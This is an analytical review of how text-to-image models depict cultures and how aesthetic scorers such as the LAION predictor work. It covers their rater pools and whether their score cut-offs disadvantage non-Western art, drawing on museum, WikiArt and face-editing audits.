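Three raters are too few to settle whether a single picture is accurate. Two of Rege and colleagues' raters noted that the picture of fjords did not show the Norwegian costume, but one gave it 1 out of 5 and the other gave it 5. Both scores make some sense, because the question was whether the item could be found in their country, and Norway has fjords. Another rater called a picture of cowboy hats accurate but gave it 1, apparently after misreading the scale. One such mistake can move a three-person average by 1.3 points. Averages over hundreds of artifacts are much steadier, so the comparisons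 between models are more reliable than the score of any one dish or costume.

The larger rater pools also disagreed. In Nayak and colleagues' study, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.32 for how well images matched the prompt, far below the alpha for skin tone in Dinkar and colleagues' study of beauty. Raters can see skin tone in a picture, but whether a greeting looks right to them depends on their age, region and family.

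All five studies use countries to stand for cultures, which hides some cultural variation. In the Swiss group, only the Swiss German evaluator consistently marked down pictures of Bavarian lederhosen, while the French speakers accepted them as Swiss. A national average would obscure this disagreement, although the Swiss German evaluator was right. The Rohingya, who have no state of their own, would not appear in a country-based test.

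Automatic metrics don't match local raters well, though they would be cheaper. Of the metrics that Nayak and colleagues tested, the best had a correlation of 0.31 with people's ratings of how well images matched the prompt. That is not far below the correlation between one person's ratings and another's, which was only 0.38. The metrics' written explanations are a bigger problem. Those from one of the two leading metrics rated only 2.19 out of 5 for overlap with the faults that people had named. Bayramli and colleagues trained a metric on their own raters' scores, but it still reached a correlation of only 0.18 on new images.

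Some developers rely on such judges anyway. *Fanar 2.0* (2026), an Arabic AI system, uses Gemini to grade its images on 12 criteria, including modest clothing, Islamic context and Arabic cultural alignment. Rege and colleagues found that an earlier version, Gemini 2.0 Flash, confused Korean details with Chinese ones and Iranian details with Egyptian ones. The current version may well be better, but its grades need to be checked against those of Arab raters. Researchers are also developing specialised judges. The one in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) gave a low score to an image that people had rejected for its unnatural Japanese taiko drums, a fault that would not show up if the image were only compared with the wording of the prompt.

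### What newer models have improved

Newer models are better at drawing what a prompt describes. GPT-Image has a large lead over the open models in Nayak and colleagues' study, and general quality has risen a great deal since then. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators gave GPT Image 1 an average of 5.25 out of 10 for general quality and GPT Image 2 an average of 9.10. These scores are weak evidence of how well the models depict cultures.

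Rege and colleagues show that years of progress in image quality did little to improve pictures of artifacts whose names the models had not learned. In a public ranking based on people's choices between pairs of images, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large led version 1.5 by enough that it would win about 93% of comparisons between them. But when local raters judged pictures made from an artifact's name alone, the newer model scored 2.99 out of 5 for cultural representativeness, against 2.72 for the older one. For similarity to real photographs, the scores were 2.40 and 2.09. FLUX.1 dev stood slightly higher than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large in the public ranking but scored only 2.81 and 2.16 on the two measures.

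Results on stereotypes are mixed. On a scale where 1 means no stereotypes, the average rating for artifacts from developing countries fell from 2.02 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 1.82 with FLUX.1 dev. The rating for artifacts from developed countries rose from 1.65 to 1.86, which helped close the gap between the two groups. Commercial models are not clearly better than open ones, since Nayak and colleagues' raters found them more stereotyped for six of the ten countries. Some products also rewrite the user's prompt in ways that add stereotypes.

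Newer releases do not always do better on unfamiliar places. *ToolArtist* (2026) reports results for Google's Nano Banana and its successor, Nano Banana Pro, on 732 humanities prompts covering 244 countries and regions. The Pro version scored lower on six of the eight measures.

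## How does an aesthetic scorer work, and whose ratings is it trained on?

*LAION-AESTHETICS* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor (LAP) as a model that predicts people's answers to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" LAP is a useful example because its code and ratings are public, which is rarely true of the scorers that companies build for their own use.

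### From an image to a score

CLIP's image network turns the picture into an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers, which LAP rescales to length 1. In IQA-PyTorch's public copy of the program, *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch*, the embedding then passes through five layers, each of which multiplies its input by learned weights and adds learned constants. The layers output 1,024 numbers, then 128, 64, 16 and finally one, which is the score.

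Most neural networks have a simple non-linear step between layers, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. LAP has none. Its five layers therefore do no more than a single layer could, because multiplying and adding five times in a row amounts to multiplying and adding once. For an image with embedding $e$, the score is

$$s(e)=w\cdot e+b=\|w\|\cos(w,e)+b$$

where $w$ is a fixed list of 768 numbers and $b$ is a constant. All that LAP has learned about taste is thus one direction in CLIP's space. An image scores highly if its embedding points that way, whether it shows a face, a teapot or a mosque.

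Training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that make the squared errors as small as possible over $N$ rated images:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(w\cdot e_i+b-\bar y_i\right)^2$$

Here $\bar y_i$ is the average rating of image $i$. The documentation, *CLIP+MLP Aesthetic Score Predictor*, describes the output as how much people like an image on average.

People may like an image for reasons other than its beauty, such as liking the dog in a photograph. Offerman (2023), in *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets*, had online workers rate pictures of buildings using Schuhmann's question and several alternatives with more support in psychology. Schuhmann's question did as well as the alternatives, and asking people to rank the pictures did worse. LAP's scores only partly matched people's ratings, and the mismatch was clearest for extreme ratings. The samples were small, and people may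 agree more easily on buildings than on faces or paintings.

### Grading, choosing and sorting

Taylor and colleagues give the example of a study, on attacks on training data, that used LAP to measure a generator's quality by the share of its images scoring above 6.5.

Developers can also use a scorer to choose which images a user receives. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents a scorer that takes both the prompt and the image as input, and uses it to select first a generator and then an image. Several generators each produce multiple images from the same prompt, and the generator with the highest average score is selected. That generator then produces batches of images over several rounds, and the scorer selects the best image in each round.

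museum-digital, a portal for museums' online collections, uses LAP to sort its objects by their thumbnail pictures, of which there are more than a million. This order is the default for some lists, such as all objects made in Berlin, but not for the results of a text search. In the developers' experience, the score depends mainly on the photography. Well-lit pictures of a single centred object come first and pictures from 1990s digital cameras come much later. Paintings also rank slightly above tools. These are impressions rather than counts, and the developers assume that some bias between subjects exists. Even a purely technical preference would have uneven effects, because a museum that can't afford a photographer would see its objects sink down the list.

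### What a cut-off does

LAP was built to filter LAION-5B, a collection of 5.86 billion images with text. Schuhmann's subsets are drawn only from the 2.37 billion images with English captions. Of these, about 1.2 billion (half) scored at least 4.5, 600 million at least 5, 12 million at least 6, and about 625,000 (about one in 3,800) at least 6.5. The first version of Stable Diffusion was trained on the subset that scored at least 5.

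A high cut-off can turn a small difference between two groups' average scores into a large difference in the share of images that pass. For example, two hypothetical groups of images, A and B, might have normally distributed scores (a bell curve) with means of 5.5 and 5.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 each. The share of a group that passes a cut-off $c$ is $\Phi\big((\mu-c)/\sigma\big)$, where $\mu$ is the group's mean, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation and $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

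| Cut-off | Share of A that passes | Share of B that passes | A's share divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 98% | 84% | 1.2 |
| 5.5 | 50% | 16% | 3.2 |
| 6.0 | 16% | 2.3% | 7 |
| 6.5 | 2.3% | 0.13% | 17 |

The average scores of A and B differ by only half a point, but an image from A is about 17 times as likely as one from B to pass a cut-off of 6.5. That cut-off is two standard deviations above A's mean and three above B's, and in a bell curve the share of images falls quickly that far from the mean. Microsoft used the cut-offs in the table for *Mage-Flow*, but with a different scorer, Aesthetic-V2.5.

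The spread of the scores matters too. If B kept the same mean but had a standard deviation of 1, 6.7% of its images would pass at 6.5, nearly three times A's share. Average scores alone therefore can't show which group a filter will favour. A filter can also use a separate cut-off for each category. Ma and colleagues selected photographs for their own dataset by taking the top 10% within each of 12 categories, because some kinds of pictures, such as those of products, tend to score low.

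LAION images with higher aesthetic scores come from a more concentrated set of websites. Taylor and colleagues found that the 25 most common web domains supplied about 36% of the images scoring 4.5 or more and about 52% of those scoring 6.5 or more. In the higher subset, sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt and 500px, replaced some of the shops and stock-photo libraries.

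Cut-offs from different scorers aren't comparable. According to LAION, the first version of LAP, trained on only 5,000 rated images, scored 120 million images above 7. The second version, the one in general use, scored only 12 million images at 6 or higher.

### Three sets of ratings

The second version learned from three datasets, whose contents Taylor and colleagues have reconstructed:

| Dataset | Images | Share of images | Average ratings per image | Raters |
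|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis (AVA) | 255,530 | 60% | 210 | Members of a photo contest site |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions (SAC) | 146,372 | 34% | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 6% | 1.5 | 18 volunteers |

The computer vision researchers Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin compiled AVA in 2012 from DPChallenge, an English-language site where photographers enter themed contests and vote on the entries. John David Pressman, then a researcher at Stability AI, created SAC by running a bot on the chat service Discord that let volunteers generate and rate images. Biderman reports in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions* that the full collection has over 238,000 images but only about 176,000 ratings. The 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of those ratings. Schuhmann added LAION-Logos so that LAP would better handle images with lettering.

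LAP was trained on one average score per image, so a single SAC volunteer's rating counted as much as the combined ratings of 210 photographers. AVA supplied more than 99% of the individual ratings but only 60% of the training images. Since most SAC images had just one rating, the 50 most active volunteers must have set the target score for roughly three in ten of LAP's training images.

The votes also measured different things. Members of DPChallenge judged each picture against the theme of its contest, such as skyscapes, and Murray and colleagues found that contests on unpleasant themes such as fear received lower votes. If the winner of a fear contest averaged 5.8 and a mediocre sunset in a skyscapes contest averaged 6.0, LAP would learn to score the sunset higher, although no voter had compared the two. The votes in SAC and LAION-Logos had no theme, so a 6 in those datasets is not equivalent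 to a 6 from DPChallenge.

Averaging then removes the disagreement between voters. A photograph that half the voters rate 1 and half rate 10 has an average of 5.5, and so does one that everybody rates 5 or 6. Murray and colleagues had kept the full spread of votes for every image, and found that the most divisive photographs were often unconventional ones, for example with innovative techniques. Training LAP on the separate votes for an image would not have preserved this information. For a predicted score $s$ and $K$ votes $y_k$ with average $\bar y$,

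$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(s-y_k)^2=(s-\bar y)^2+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(y_k-\bar y)^2$$

The last term measures how much the voters disagreed. It doesn't contain $s$, so no choice of score can reduce it, and the best prediction is the average whether or not the voters agreed. A scorer would also have to predict the spread of votes to distinguish a divisive picture from a bland one.

### Were the raters Western?

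Taylor and colleagues describe the raters as mainly English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. For AVA, they infer this from the site's language and from a World Bank estimate that less than a third of the world's people used the internet at the time, adding that most of those users lived in Western countries. The last claim is weak for the later years, since China had more internet users than the United States by 2008. The site's language is better evidence, though it wouldn't have kept out photographers from India or Singapore. Most of the raters were probably Western, but nobody has measured the proportion.

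The evidence for SAC is no firmer. Its documentation calls the raters "largely WEIRD", but this is not based on a survey. Pressman assumed that most of them lived in the United States and Europe. Later writers have sometimes left out that this was an assumption. In *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste*, Caldas Vianna writes that Pressman acknowledged that most votes came from WEIRD people, and expands the W as "white" where Pressman wrote "Western". The identity of the 18 people who rated LAION-Logos is unknown.

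The raters' interests are better documented than their nationalities. The AVA voters took part in photography contests. Pressman warned that the SAC ratings would lean towards science, fantasy and the "nerdy", because most participants were open-source AI developers and enthusiasts. An enthusiast in India was more likely to vote than an American with no interest in image generation. Caldas Vianna's objection that such pools leave out people who don't use generators, or computers at all, is better supported.

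It's also unclear how much the raters' location mattered. Offerman found no effect of region on how much people liked the pictures of buildings, although this was a side analysis in a small study.

Taylor and colleagues go further and conclude that LAP follows the taste of one white Western man, its founder, Schuhmann. They base this partly on a ten-minute video in which he explains how he built LAP. He looked at the images the simple linear model ranked highly and chose it because he preferred its rankings, although he reported that some networks with non-linear steps predicted the raters' answers slightly better. He also included each dataset once because the results suited his "subjective taste".

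Schuhmann's taste had a real influence, but only on which model was chosen. The weights in LAP still come from other people's ratings, and the rejected models were trained on ratings too. How much his taste mattered depends on how differently those models rank images. The developer camenduru has re-posted a linear and a ReLU model in *improved-aesthetic-predictor*, both trained on AVA and LAION-Logos. A researcher could measure the difference by scoring the same million images with each and counting how many get above 6.5 from only one model. Without such a test, the claim is a better description of how Schuhmann selected the model than of what the model learned.

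Schuhmann seems to have regarded LAP as a draft. He invited volunteers to improve it and admitted he could no longer find some of the code for preparing the data. LAION had not released a successor by January 2026.

### Newer rater pools

LAION tried to collect more ratings through the Stable Horde, a network of volunteers who generate images for one another on their own computers. *The image ratings are flooding in!* reports that the network gathered nearly 192,000 ratings in about two weeks, more than the whole of SAC. The ratings came in much faster but from the same sort of people, and about 91% came through a single app, ArtBot.

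Other researchers paid their raters and asked them to compare images instead of marking them out of ten. Both images in a pair come from the same prompt, which avoids the problem with AVA's contest themes. The scorer then learns scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ that reproduce people's choices:

$$P(\text{image 1 wins})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

If two images have equal scores, each has an even chance of winning the comparison. An image that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Ma and colleagues' scorer also predicts a range for each score, so it can represent uncertainty about a close pair.

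For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) employed 57 contractors, 50 to rank images and 7 to check the rankings. There were 32 women and 25 men, 37 were between 25 and 35, and none had special training in art. In the training set, a single person ranked each group of four images, so each ranking reflects only that person's taste. In the test set, ten people ranked each group. They agreed 93% of the time when comparing an image from GLIDE, a weak early generator, with one from Stable Diffusion 2.0, but only 65% of the time when comparing images from two versions of Stable Diffusion. They evidently agreed much more about which pictures were bad than about which of two decent pictures was better.

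Some projects selected their raters for agreement. For *ImageReward* (2023), an annotation company tested candidates and rejected those whose judgments differed too much from the researchers' and from the other annotators'. Of those who were kept, 95.8% had at least a college-level education.

Ma and colleagues set a stricter test for *HPSv3*. Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs of images, with an agreement rate of 80%. Candidate annotators then had to match the artists' verdict on at least 16 of 20 pairs. If each artist sided with the majority 80% of the time, more than a third of the artists would have failed this test. Between 9 and 19 of the accepted annotators judged each pair, and only pairs with a confidence level above 95% entered the training set. This confidence is an estimate that can be higher than the share of annotators who agreed. For example, a pair on which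 eight of nine agreed had a confidence of 98%.

The annotators were 56% women and 44% men, and 88.95% of them were aged between 18 and 40. Ma and colleagues consider this an advantage because young people know current fashions. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider the pool narrow. They also object that the two agreement tests discard exactly the pairs where unconventional preferences would appear. The second objection is stronger, because the same tests would also have removed unconventional preferences from an older pool.

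However, both criticisms apply to only part of the scorer's training data. About 652,000 of the 1.52 million pairs, or 43%, went through this process. The rest came from *ImageReward*, contractors for Wu and colleagues, visitors to a web application called Pick-a-Pic, and Midjourney users. Nobody recorded the ages of the Pick-a-Pic visitors or the Midjourney users.

The teams behind these three paid pools worked mainly in Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing, so many of the raters were probably Chinese. The published profiles cover age, gender, education or occupation but not nationality, so this is an inference, like calling the AVA voters Western. If it is right, "Western raters" poorly describes the people who rated images for several widely used scorers.

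Wu and colleagues recruited raters in Asia, but this did not make the images they judged any less Western. The prompts came from English image captions and a database of requests to Stable Diffusion. In that database, 28.5% of the prompts mentioned the art site ArtStation and about 15% named the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski. The researchers used ChatGPT to remove most of these style words, but raters could still only choose between images generated for such requests, so a rater who preferred ink paintings could not choose one if neither generator had produced one.

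*PAM∃LA*, by Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, describes a newer dataset that includes detailed demographic information with each person's ratings of generated images. Researchers could use it to check such guesses about raters.

### What developers disclose about their filters

Reports on open models from 2026 show that aesthetic filtering is still routine. *JoyAI-Image* (2026) required a score of at least 3.0 in the first stage of pre-training and 4.6 in the next two. In later stages it also used a second scorer, ArtiMuse, with cut-offs of 60 and then 65. The open dataset *MONET* (2026) excluded images that scored below 5.0 from its two largest sources. Together with a minimum resolution and later processing, this reduced the LAION part from 2.1 billion images to 46.3 million. *SeFi-Image* (2026) used minimum scores for aesthetics, composition and clarity of subject to choose about 650,000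 images for fine-tuning. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) also filtered images for visual appeal, with the stated aim of keeping a mix of realistic, artistic and design-oriented styles.

These accounts give more detail about score cut-offs than about who rated the images. *WeLM-Image* describes Tencent's scorer but doesn't identify the people or models that compared its training images. The scorer is meant to capture the company's own criteria for appealing and trainable images, but readers can't tell whose taste those criteria reflect.

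An aesthetic filter doesn't need raters. *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) used SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP, to measure how close each image was to phrases such as "a beautiful high quality photograph" and to a set of negative phrases, then converted the two similarities into a score between 0 and 1. The standard of beauty then comes from the developers' choice of phrases and from the images that people on the web had captioned in similar words. One of the phrases describes a photograph and another a professional photograph, which would put a good woodcut at a disadvantage.

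Some companies disclose far less. Stability AI named the LAION datasets as sources for early versions of Stable Diffusion, but the documentation for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large mentions only synthetic data and filtered public data. Taylor and colleagues suspect that lawsuits and criticism have made developers more secretive.

At least one recent developer avoided most filtering. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a training set of about 3 billion images from which the engineers removed only duplicates and AI-generated pictures, though the original sources had already applied some checks. The engineers recorded defects such as watermarks and blurred faces in the captions so that the model could learn what they were. In a preliminary experiment, they trained one model on data with extra filters for size, shape, brightness, saturation, watermarks and similar properties, and another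 without them. The extra filters lowered the score on OneIG, a general test of image generation, from 0.436 to 0.348. Most of the decline was in lettering, where the score fell from 0.524 to 0.118. The experiment shows that removing apparently poor images can make a generator worse, but it did not test filtering by aesthetic score.

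## Do aesthetic scorers rank non-Western images lower?

A scorer with Western taste would give Western art higher scores than comparable art from elsewhere. To test LAP for this bias, Taylor and colleagues ran it on 249,351 public-domain images from New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art (the Met) and 81,444 images from WikiArt, a volunteer-edited online encyclopaedia of visual art. They also studied the captions of LAION-Aesthetics, a dataset of roughly 1.2 billion web images that LAP scored at 4.5 or more. In all three collections, they focused on images scoring 6.5 or more, because researchers often treat that score as the threshold for high quality.

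### The museum images

Only 177 of the Met's images scored 6.5 or higher, about one in 1,400. These were 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours, 15 photographs, two drawings, one tempera painting and one piece of stained glass. None were African, Oceanian, Native American, Islamic, Egyptian or ancient West Asian. Taylor and colleagues conclude that LAP scores art according to white, Western taste, and call this an "imperial gaze".

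Their own figures for the museum's departments fit that conclusion less well than the list of 177 does:

| Department | Median score | Images | Images at 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 5.73 | 2,289 | 35 (1.5%) |
| Photographs | 5.41 | 6,685 | 15 (0.22%) |
| Drawings and Prints | 5.06 | 60,889 | 13 (0.02%) |
| Asian Art | 4.93 | 30,597 | 60 (0.20%) |
| The American Wing | 4.86 | 12,292 | 49 (0.40%) |
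| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 4.71 | 6,191 | 0 |
| Medieval Art | 4.70 | 6,887 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 4.65 | 13,269 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 4.56 | 13,054 | 0 |
| Ancient West Asian Art | 4.41 | 6,093 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 4.29 | 30,011 | 0 |

Greek and Roman art has the lowest median score in the museum, although it is central to the Western tradition. European sculpture and decorative arts have a median of 4.73, almost the same as the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. The zeros in the last column also cover similar numbers of Western and non-Western images. None of the 39,156 images from the Greek and Roman department, the medieval department and the Cloisters (the Met's branch for medieval European art) reached 6.5. Neither did any of the 38,607 images from the African, American and Oceanian, Egyptian, Islamic and ancient West Asian departments.

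The comparison between Asian and American art depends on the score cutoff. Asian Art has a higher median score than the American Wing, and a slightly larger share of its images reached 6. But American Wing images reached 6.5 about twice as often.

The widest gap in the table is within Western art. Works in European Paintings passed about 70 times as often as those in Drawings and Prints, a department that is also largely European and American.

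The Asian Art department's scores do give some support to the Western-bias reading. The department had 60 images scoring 6.5 or more, the same as the number of Japanese woodblock prints, so apparently none of its Chinese, Korean or Indian works passed. Hokusai (32 images) and Hiroshige (23), both known for their landscapes, made 55 of the 60 prints. China's much older landscape tradition seems to have produced no high scores. There are more mundane explanations, though. For example, CLIP's image network takes a small square picture, so a long Chinese handscroll must be cropped at the ends or shrunk to a thin strip before LAP can score it.

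The absence of African work could be due to chance. If every department had passed at the museum's average rate, the one for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania would have had only about four images at 6.5, so a zero would not be very surprising. The stronger evidence is that none of its images reached even 6. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that this department is a leftover of the colonial category of "primitive art", which grouped three unrelated regions together. Its collection also reflects what Western collectors chose to acquire. A museum in Dakar or Lagos with a large collection of modern painting might well get quite different scores.

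### Medium and subject

The rival explanation is that LAP gives high scores to flat, realistic pictures of landscapes, cities and people, and that the departments differ in how many such pictures they own. A Greek vase and a Benin bronze would then score low for the same reason. Taylor and colleagues accept part of this, suggesting that a preference for figurative, two-dimensional art may partly explain the museum results. The many photographs in LAP's training data could explain this preference. Taylor and colleagues think LAP would be better described as a measure of photorealism than of beauty.

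WikiArt helps to test this because its images come mostly from Western artists working between the mid-1800s and the mid-1900s. It can't show how LAP treats other cultures, but it does show how much the scores vary when the culture stays roughly the same:

| Genre or style | Median score | Share at 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscape | 5.97 | 11.7% |
| Portrait | 5.90 | 4.9% |
| Landscape | 5.87 | 3.8% |
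| Abstract painting | 4.94 | 0% |
| Realism | 5.87 | 5.9% |
| Impressionism | 5.89 | 4.9% |
| Cubism | 5.50 | 0.5% |
| Pop art | 5.05 | 0.1% |

Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39% of the WikiArt images but 73% of those that scored 6.5 or higher. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached the 6.5 cut-off. Works by Picasso, Warhol and Dalí all scored lower than those by Édouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, two much less influential painters of French city scenes. Of the 384 pictures by Cortès and Blanchard, 376 reached the cut-off.

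Those two painters probably distort the figure for cityscapes. If WikiArt files all their pictures under that genre, they supplied about 70% of the cityscapes that passed. Without them, the share of cityscapes that passed would fall from 11.7% to about 3.9%, about the same as for landscapes. LAP may give high scores to a particular kind of glowing boulevard rather than to cityscapes in general.

Taylor and colleagues also looked at a small random sample of images from each range of scores. All 27 of the high-scoring images showed landscapes or nature (11), cities (9) or people (7). Half of the 40 images that scored below 5.5 showed inanimate objects.

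All this supports the rival explanation, but "photorealism" seems too narrow a name for what LAP rewards, and "recognisable scenes on a flat surface" fits the results better. Impressionist paintings have visible brushstrokes and blurred forms, yet they have a slightly higher median score than Realist ones. Hokusai's prints, with their dark outlines and flat areas of colour, don't look like photographs either. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), from Baidu, describes LAP as giving disproportionately high scores to anime, casual snapshots and AI-generated images. This is weak evidence, because the report illustrates it with only a few chosen pictures and presents Baidu's own scorer. Still, anime and Japanese prints both have outlines and flat colour, and usually show recognisable people and places.

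Baidu's team also compared LAP's ranking of 1,000 images with the judgments of people with professional backgrounds in art, design and photography, several of whom came from Chinese art schools. The correlation was only 0.29. Two newer scorers reached only 0.43 and 0.45 on the same images, so poor transfer to kinds of pictures the scorers weren't trained on is a more likely reason for the low correlations than a difference between Western and Chinese taste.

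Other scorers can also give canonical Western art low scores. Guo and colleagues report that HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while polished AI-generated images can score around 10 to 15.

### How a preference for certain pictures excludes traditions

Even if LAP had no preference between cultures, its preference between kinds of picture could still remove some traditions almost entirely. The share of a culture's images that pass a cut-off is

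$$P(\text{pass}\mid c)=\sum_m P(m\mid c)\,P(\text{pass}\mid m,c)$$

where $c$ is the culture and $m$ is the kind of work, such as a painted landscape or a carved figure. The term $P(m\mid c)$ is the share of the culture's images that are of that kind, and $P(\text{pass}\mid m,c)$ is how often they pass. A scorer that preferred Western art as such would pass a Western landscape more often than an equally realistic one from India. On the rival explanation, the pass rate for each kind of work is the same everywhere, and only the mix of works differs.

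Suppose a scorer passes 2% of flat pictures of people and places, regardless of origin, and rejects everything else. If such pictures make up 50% of one collection and 5% of another, the scorer will pass 1% of the first collection and 0.1% of the second. This tenfold gap would arise without any cultural preference in the scorer.

The mix of works reflects differences between artistic traditions rather than accidents of museum storage. Many of the most admired works of Islamic art are calligraphy, geometric ornament or tilework, and sculptors in much of West and Central Africa worked in wood, ivory and bronze. Oil painting on canvas, with a single viewpoint and consistent shadows, is largely a European invention. A rule that favors realistic painted scenes therefore favors a style that European painters chose more often than most others did. It also puts later Europeans who abandoned that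 style at a disadvantage, which is why Taylor and colleagues think LAP devalues modern art as well as non-Western art.

Whether a scorer gives lower scores to certain kinds of work or to non-Western work in general, a generator trained on the images it selects may get few examples of Kufic script or Kuba cloth. The difference matters more to a developer who wants to fix the problem. Separate cut-offs for paintings, textiles and sculpture would help if the scorer only gave lower scores to certain kinds of work, but they would not correct a preference for Western paintings over Indian ones.

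### A comparison matched by medium

Nobody seems to have run the test that would separate the two explanations, although the Met's images and LAP are both public. It would divide the images into groups of the same medium and subject, such as painted landscapes, studio portraits, carved figures and woven textiles. Each group would need enough Western and non-Western examples. The simplest analysis is a regression

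$$s_i=\alpha_{k(i)}+\beta W_i+\varepsilon_i$$

where $s_i$ is the score of image $i$, $\alpha_{k(i)}$ is the average score for non-Western works in its group, $W_i$ is 1 for Western works and 0 for others, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever remains. The number of interest is $\beta$, the average advantage of Western works over others of the same medium and subject. If it is close to zero, medium and subject explain the gap between departments. If it is clearly positive, LAP also gives some advantage to Western work as such. The test should compare the shares that reach 6 and 6.5 as well as the averages.

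Researchers should also control for differences in photography by cropping out frames and silk mounts, putting objects against the same background, and excluding old, badly lit record shots. Otherwise, $\beta$ will partly measure how much each department spent on photography. They should also use several named traditions instead of a single "non-Western" category, because high scores for Japanese images could easily hide low scores for Chinese ones.

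The existing results allow only rough comparisons between similar kinds of work. The medians for European sculpture and for the African, American and Oceanian department are nearly identical, which suggests little Western advantage among three-dimensional objects. Among portrait photographers, the Boston partnership Southworth and Hawes and the Japanese photographer Suzuki Shin'ichi each had four high-scoring images. However, the first comparison mixes silverware with masks, and the second doesn't include the number of portraits that did not score high.

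Comparing works with the same subject matter doesn't always remove a cultural gap. *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026) graded critiques that 15 vision-language models wrote of Chinese and Western art. Critiques of Western art scored 0.74 standard deviations higher, and the gap grew to 0.93 among landscapes alone. Differences in subject matter were an obvious explanation for the gap, but they did not account for it. These grades are for writing about pictures, not the pictures themselves, so the gap could just mean that the models know less about Chinese art.

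Researchers should also limit which traits they match. If they compared only works with equal degrees of realism, they would exclude Persian miniatures and most Chinese ink paintings, or keep only the least typical ones. A finding that LAP scores realistic Persian paintings fairly would be little evidence that it scores more typical ones fairly.

### People in the captions

For the web images, Taylor and colleagues had no museum records, so they searched the captions for words that refer to groups of people. They measured how strongly each group of words went with high scores using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

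$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,H)=\log\frac{P(w,H)}{P(w)\,P(H)}=\log\frac{P(w\mid H)}{P(w)}$$

Here $w$ means the caption contains one of the words, and $H$ means the image scored at least 6.5. If 2% of all captions and 4% of high-scoring images' captions mention women, the ratio is 2 and the PMI is positive. If the two shares are equal, the ratio is 1 and the PMI is 0. A negative PMI means the words are rarer in the captions of high-scoring images than in all captions.

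The same ratio gives the change in an image's chance of passing. About one in 1,900 images in the LAION-Aesthetics data scored 6.5 or higher. If a word's ratio were 2, an image with that word in its caption would have about a one in 960 chance. Taylor and colleagues don't state which base of logarithm they used, so readers can rank their values but can't convert them back into ratios.

Captions that mention women were more common among high-scoring images than chance would predict, and captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less common. Mentions of Hindu, Buddhist and Christian communities were also more common than chance would predict, while mentions of Jews and Muslims were less common. Asian and African communities did better than Latin American, Caucasian and European ones. Neither the religious nor the regional pattern separates Western from non-Western groups.

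Captions rarely mention that someone is white, so a portrait of a Danish woman captioned "woman by a window" counts as an image of a woman but not of a European. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how LAP scores European faces.

The words in a caption are also related to the type of picture. "African" may well appear under photographs of elephants at sunset, and "Buddhist" under temples in the mountains, and LAP tends to score such landscapes highly. A small nature photography agency was among the 25 largest sources of high-scoring images. Shops supplied many of the lower-scoring ones, and a caption such as "men's leather belt" mentions men even though nobody is in the picture. Product pictures alone can't explain the difference between the sexes, because shops sell women's products too. Separating the effect of who is pictured from the effect of the type of picture would require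 comparing portraits with portraits, as with the museum images.

### Changing one face at a time

In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) avoided comparing unlike images by changing only the lightness of the skin in each image of a person and recording how the score changed. The experiment used 210 photographs of real faces and 54 faces generated by Stable Diffusion XL. Each face had seven versions: the original, three with darker skin and three with lighter skin.

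For the real photographs, LAP gave its highest scores to versions near the original lightness and lower scores to both darker and lighter ones. A simple bias towards pale skin would have made the scores rise steadily with lightness.

| Result for LAP | Generated faces | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a change in either direction | None detectable | 0.074 |
| Difference between lighter and darker versions | 0.211 in favour of darker | 0.032 in favour of lighter |
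| Shift in skin tone when LAP picks the best of four versions | 26.1° darker | No detectable shift |

The degrees in the last row measure skin tone, and a difference of 26 degrees is roughly one step on the Fitzpatrick scale. An audit that used only generated faces would have suggested that LAP has a strong bias toward darker skin. With real faces, the bias was toward lighter skin and less than a sixth as large.

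Xu then applied the same change of lightness to everything except the skin. The score fell about as much as before, which suggests that LAP was not reacting to skin in particular. Blurring the whole picture lowered the score about six times as much as changing the skin. Xu describes this as a preference for fidelity to the original image, but LAP never receives the original, so it can't be measuring fidelity directly. Perhaps it responds to natural-looking exposure, since cameras and photographers usually get the exposure about right and most changes make it worse.

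The reversal between generated and real faces is harder to explain. Xu attributes it to differences in lighting and composition that appear when Stable Diffusion XL draws people with different skin tones. But the study compared each generated face with darker and lighter versions of itself, so differences in composition between faces can't produce the effect on their own. The generated faces may have been too bright or glossy to begin with, so that darkening improved them as pictures. LAP's results on synthetic faces did not carry over to photographs. For PickScore, another of the four scorers in the study, the shift in selected skin tone was in the same direction on photographs but smaller.

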